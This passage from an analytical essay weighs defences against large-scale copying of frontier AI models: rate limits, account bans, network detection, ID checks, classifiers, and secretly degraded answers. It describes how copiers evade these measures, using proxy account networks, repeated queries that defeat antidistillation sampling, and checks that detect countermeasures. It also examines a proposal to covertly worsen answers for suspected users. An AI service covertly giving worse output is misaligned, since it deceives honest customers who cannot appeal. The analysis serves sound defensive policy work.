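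Even 860 exchanges a day is only one every 100 seconds, and a programmer's agent can easily work faster than that because it needs a new exchange after each command it runs. Moonshot's relay averaged at most six a day per account, fewer than many people send to a chatbot. If its traffic was evenly spread, only a cap below six a day could have made Moonshot open another account.

These averages are rough. Some accounts surely did more than others, and proxy accounts often carry several customers' traffic, so an account's total use may have been higher. Zhipu's figure assumes that all 3 million exchanges went through the 273 accounts. If those accounts carried only the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted in Zhipu's process for cleaning up reasoning traces, the average was about 280.

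Spending caps probably hinder copiers more than request caps do. At two cents an exchange, a $500 monthly cap allows about 830 exchanges a day, close to Alibaba's average at its peak. The match may be a coincidence, since Anthropic has not published what the exchanges cost or which limits applied to the accounts. But limits of some kind presumably help explain why the copiers ran thousands of accounts instead of a few. A network that large leaves traces that a single busy customer would not, and this may be rate limits' most useful effect against copying.

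Even this does not stop small campaigns. The DeepSeek campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February involved just over 150,000 exchanges. Six accounts, each making 860 exchanges a day, could complete that many in a month.

### Query budgets and data budgets

The formula counts every exchange as equally useful, which is too simple for copying. Libon and colleagues describe a copier by its query budget, data budget and interface profile. The query budget is the total number of requests it can make, and the data budget is the number of distinct questions it has available to ask. The interface profile is what the API accepts and returns, such as whether it provides token probabilities or a full reasoning trace.

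Rate limits restrict only how many requests a user can send. A copier with one million good questions and four million requests can ask each question four times and keep the best answer. If rate limits halve its requests, it can still get two answers to each question. A lab that buys saved conversations doesn't need to send any requests.

Libon and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, a defence that changes the teacher model's choice of words so that a student model trained on them learns less. In the original evaluation, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher's accuracy fell by 20%, but the copier could make only one request per question. With twice as many requests as questions, and some tidying of the text, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy under the three weakest settings of the defence.

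The stronger settings make the teacher wrong more often, so honest customers also have to repeat requests to get correct answers. Libon and colleagues therefore limited the copier to the number of requests an honest customer would need, and the student model again recovered nearly all of its accuracy. Request limits cannot repair this defence, because a limit low enough to stop the copier would also leave honest customers with wrong answers.

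The experiment used small models and 5,231 school maths problems, so the exact numbers may not carry over to frontier models. The argument about honest customers applies to any defence that works by giving everyone worse answers.

### How long an account survives

A copier's costs also depend on how soon the developer closes its accounts. If each account survives L days, the copier needs Q/(cL) of them. Here is what that means for a campaign the size of Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges in 92 days:

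| Daily allowance | Life of an account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.26 each | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 860 | 92 days | 1,900 | $500 | $57,000 |
| 430 | 92 days | 3,800 | $1,000 | $115,000 |
| 860 | 7 days | 25,000 | $6,500 | $750,000 |
| 50 | 7 days | 431,000 | $112,000 | $13 million |

Halving the allowance adds at most $58,000. Closing accounts within a week adds as much as about $700,000 and doesn't slow honest customers down, as long as the developer closes the right accounts. In the last row, new accounts also get a low allowance for their first week. This inconveniences honest newcomers, but an abuser whose accounts are all closed within that week never gets a higher allowance. Anthropic's Evaluation tier already gives some new accounts lower limits, and the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum usage.

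Rate limits, fast bans and identity checks multiply one another's effect. If accounts are cheap, even the scenario in the last row costs only $112,000, a very small expense for a large technology company. A strict limit also achieves little when accounts last three months, even if they are expensive.

### Finding accounts that belong together

A developer has to recognise accounts to close them within days, and six exchanges a day is not suspicious. Developers therefore look for connections between accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic now tries to trace suspected proxy accounts to one organisation and act against them together. But when it banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second.

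The queries themselves may reveal a copying campaign when payment and network records do not. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) added simulated copying campaigns to a log of real chatbot conversations. In each campaign, 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or fewer than five per account per day. Monitors that analyzed each account separately caught almost nothing. A monitor that checked for groups of accounts with related queries caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms.

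That result is impressive for such light traffic, but copiers made up at least 14% of the accounts observed. Khilar found no usable detector when their share was 2.5% or less. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, 50 copiers would make up 0.05%. Splitting the customers into 500 groups of 200 would not solve the problem, because the copiers would be scattered among the groups. A 2% false alarm rate would also produce about ten false alarms a week.

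The monitor is more promising once a developer has found part of a network. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it recovered 96% to 100% of them. The test favored the monitor, since Khilar gave it the campaign's size and set the alarm threshold with hindsight.

Honest testing looks much like copying. When a simulated team ran a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, the alarm went off in 79% to 80% of weeks, as often as it did for copiers. A company comparing models before buying one might run the same kind of test. Khilar also warns that campaigns which pass on real users' requests, as Moonshot's and DeepSeek's did, may be impossible to detect from the questions alone. The study is one independent researcher's work on consumer chats, and API traffic could be easier or harder to monitor.

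### Identity checks and the price of access

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked selected users for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Qian. Such checks raise the price of an account in the formula. Qian argues that they seldom stop determined users, and that each new control has created a market for getting around it.

The best evidence that the controls have not made access scarce is that resellers in China offer Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Scarcity would probably have pushed the resale price above the official one. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a reseller can also charge less by substituting a weaker model or selling its customers' conversations.

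Checks triggered by suspicion also affect innocent customers. Most of Moonshot's proxy accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Qian reports that Singapore also had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April, and suggests that disguised Chinese traffic accounts for some of it. A developer that treats Singaporean accounts as suspect would ask many ordinary customers for their documents.

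### Screening content and changing answers

Other defences act on users' requests or the model's responses, regardless of how many accounts each user has. The table compares these defences with measures that act on accounts.

| Measure | Misuse it hinders most | Main cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Casual abuse and poorly funded projects | Slower work and interruptions at busy times |
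| Linking accounts | Copying and large scams | Wrongful bans, especially for teams that test models |
| Identity checks | Projects that need many accounts | Less privacy, and no access without accepted documents |
| Classifiers | Known dangers in biology and hacking | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Trusted access | Dual-use biology and security work | Paperwork, and exclusion of people without a recognised institution |
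| Summarised reasoning | Copying | Less chance to check how the model reached its answer |
| Altered responses | Copying | Worse answers without warning |

If a project needs Q answered requests and a classifier blocks a share b of those sent, the abuser must send Q/(1 − b) requests. A classifier that blocks 99% makes the abuser send 100 times as many. To get the same effect from a rate limit, a developer would have to cut every user's allowance to a hundredth. The classifier loses this advantage if the abuser finds a kind of request that reliably gets through, as one lab did after its trial of more than 12,000 requests.

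Classifiers have at least one clear success against copying. Zhipu stopped trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results, although it then turned to other models. But classifiers let through the orthopoxvirus application and the dating personas. Anthropic describes no copier that gave up because of a rate limit.

When a project needs only one account, a developer can still make that account hard to get. Trusted access does this in biology by requiring an institution's backing, which is much harder to buy than a $30 iris scan. However, some of the scientists in Anthropic's biology cases had such backing.

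Summarising the reasoning trace makes copied answers less useful, but student models in experiments by Allouah and colleagues still learned from commercial models' summaries. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. This presumably gives honest developers less flexibility to correct or shorten long conversations.

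Defences that rewrite or distort answers take extra computing time. Generating text takes about 1.6 times as long with a relatively light defence that Allouah and colleagues designed, and 2.9 times as long with the strongest earlier defence. They also found that a student model that gave more weight to the most useful answers scored roughly 50% higher than the usual tests of these defences had suggested. If a developer applied such a defence to everyone, honest customers would wait longer for worse text, and copiers would still learn a good deal.

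### Secretly worse answers

The US agencies suggest altering responses only for suspected copiers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the changes could include shallower reasoning, a different correct route to the answer, or a different style. Developers would not tell the customer, because a copier who knew could switch to another account. However, the agencies say developers should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

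This proposal depends on identifying copiers accurately. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else would flag 900 copiers and 1,980 honest customers. More than two thirds of the customers who got worse answers would be honest.

Customers can appeal the loss of an account, but they can't appeal a change to their answers that they don't know about. SecureWorld points out that honest customers with heavy traffic may now wonder whether a developer is secretly downgrading their results. Copiers can more easily find out. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies already run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures. The secrecy could therefore fail against the experienced copiers it is meant for and mainly deceive customers who have no reason to check.

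The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that it is particularly challenging to act against copying without discouraging authorised distillation, because the technique is dual use. A developer could reduce the harm to honest customers by blocking suspicious requests openly, or by asking for identification before it changes anything.

### What abusers can do without an account

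These measures can prevent at most the harm that a frontier model adds beyond the best alternative. Suppose a scam would earn $100,000 with Claude and $90,000 with an open-weight model on the scammer's own computers, at the same running cost. The scammer will put up with limits until they cost $10,000, and then switch. Limits stricter than that would still burden honest customers but have no further effect on the scam.

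The alternative may also be another company's model, as it was for the platform behind the chikungunya project. In that case, Anthropic's safeguards only change which model receives the request.

Substitution probably matters most in fraud, where older models already write persuasive messages. In hacking, its importance depends on the target. A DeepSeek model helped people considerably in the trial by Yu and colleagues, but even GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the harder Zero Energy network. Restricting the newest models should make a real difference against targets like that until open-weight models catch up.

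Even a developer that kept every abuser away from a new ability would delay misuse only until open-weight models caught up, which has recently taken four to ten months. Software makers can fix many flaws in eight months, so the delay is useful against hacking. It is less useful in biology if protection depends on a new law on screening DNA orders.

Copying can shorten the delay that restrictions impose on every other kind of misuse. Several of the accused labs publish their models' parameters, so abilities they copy from Claude can reach people whom Anthropic has banned. If copying cuts the gap between Claude and models with published parameters from eight months to six, restrictions on hacking and biology will delay misuse for a quarter less time.
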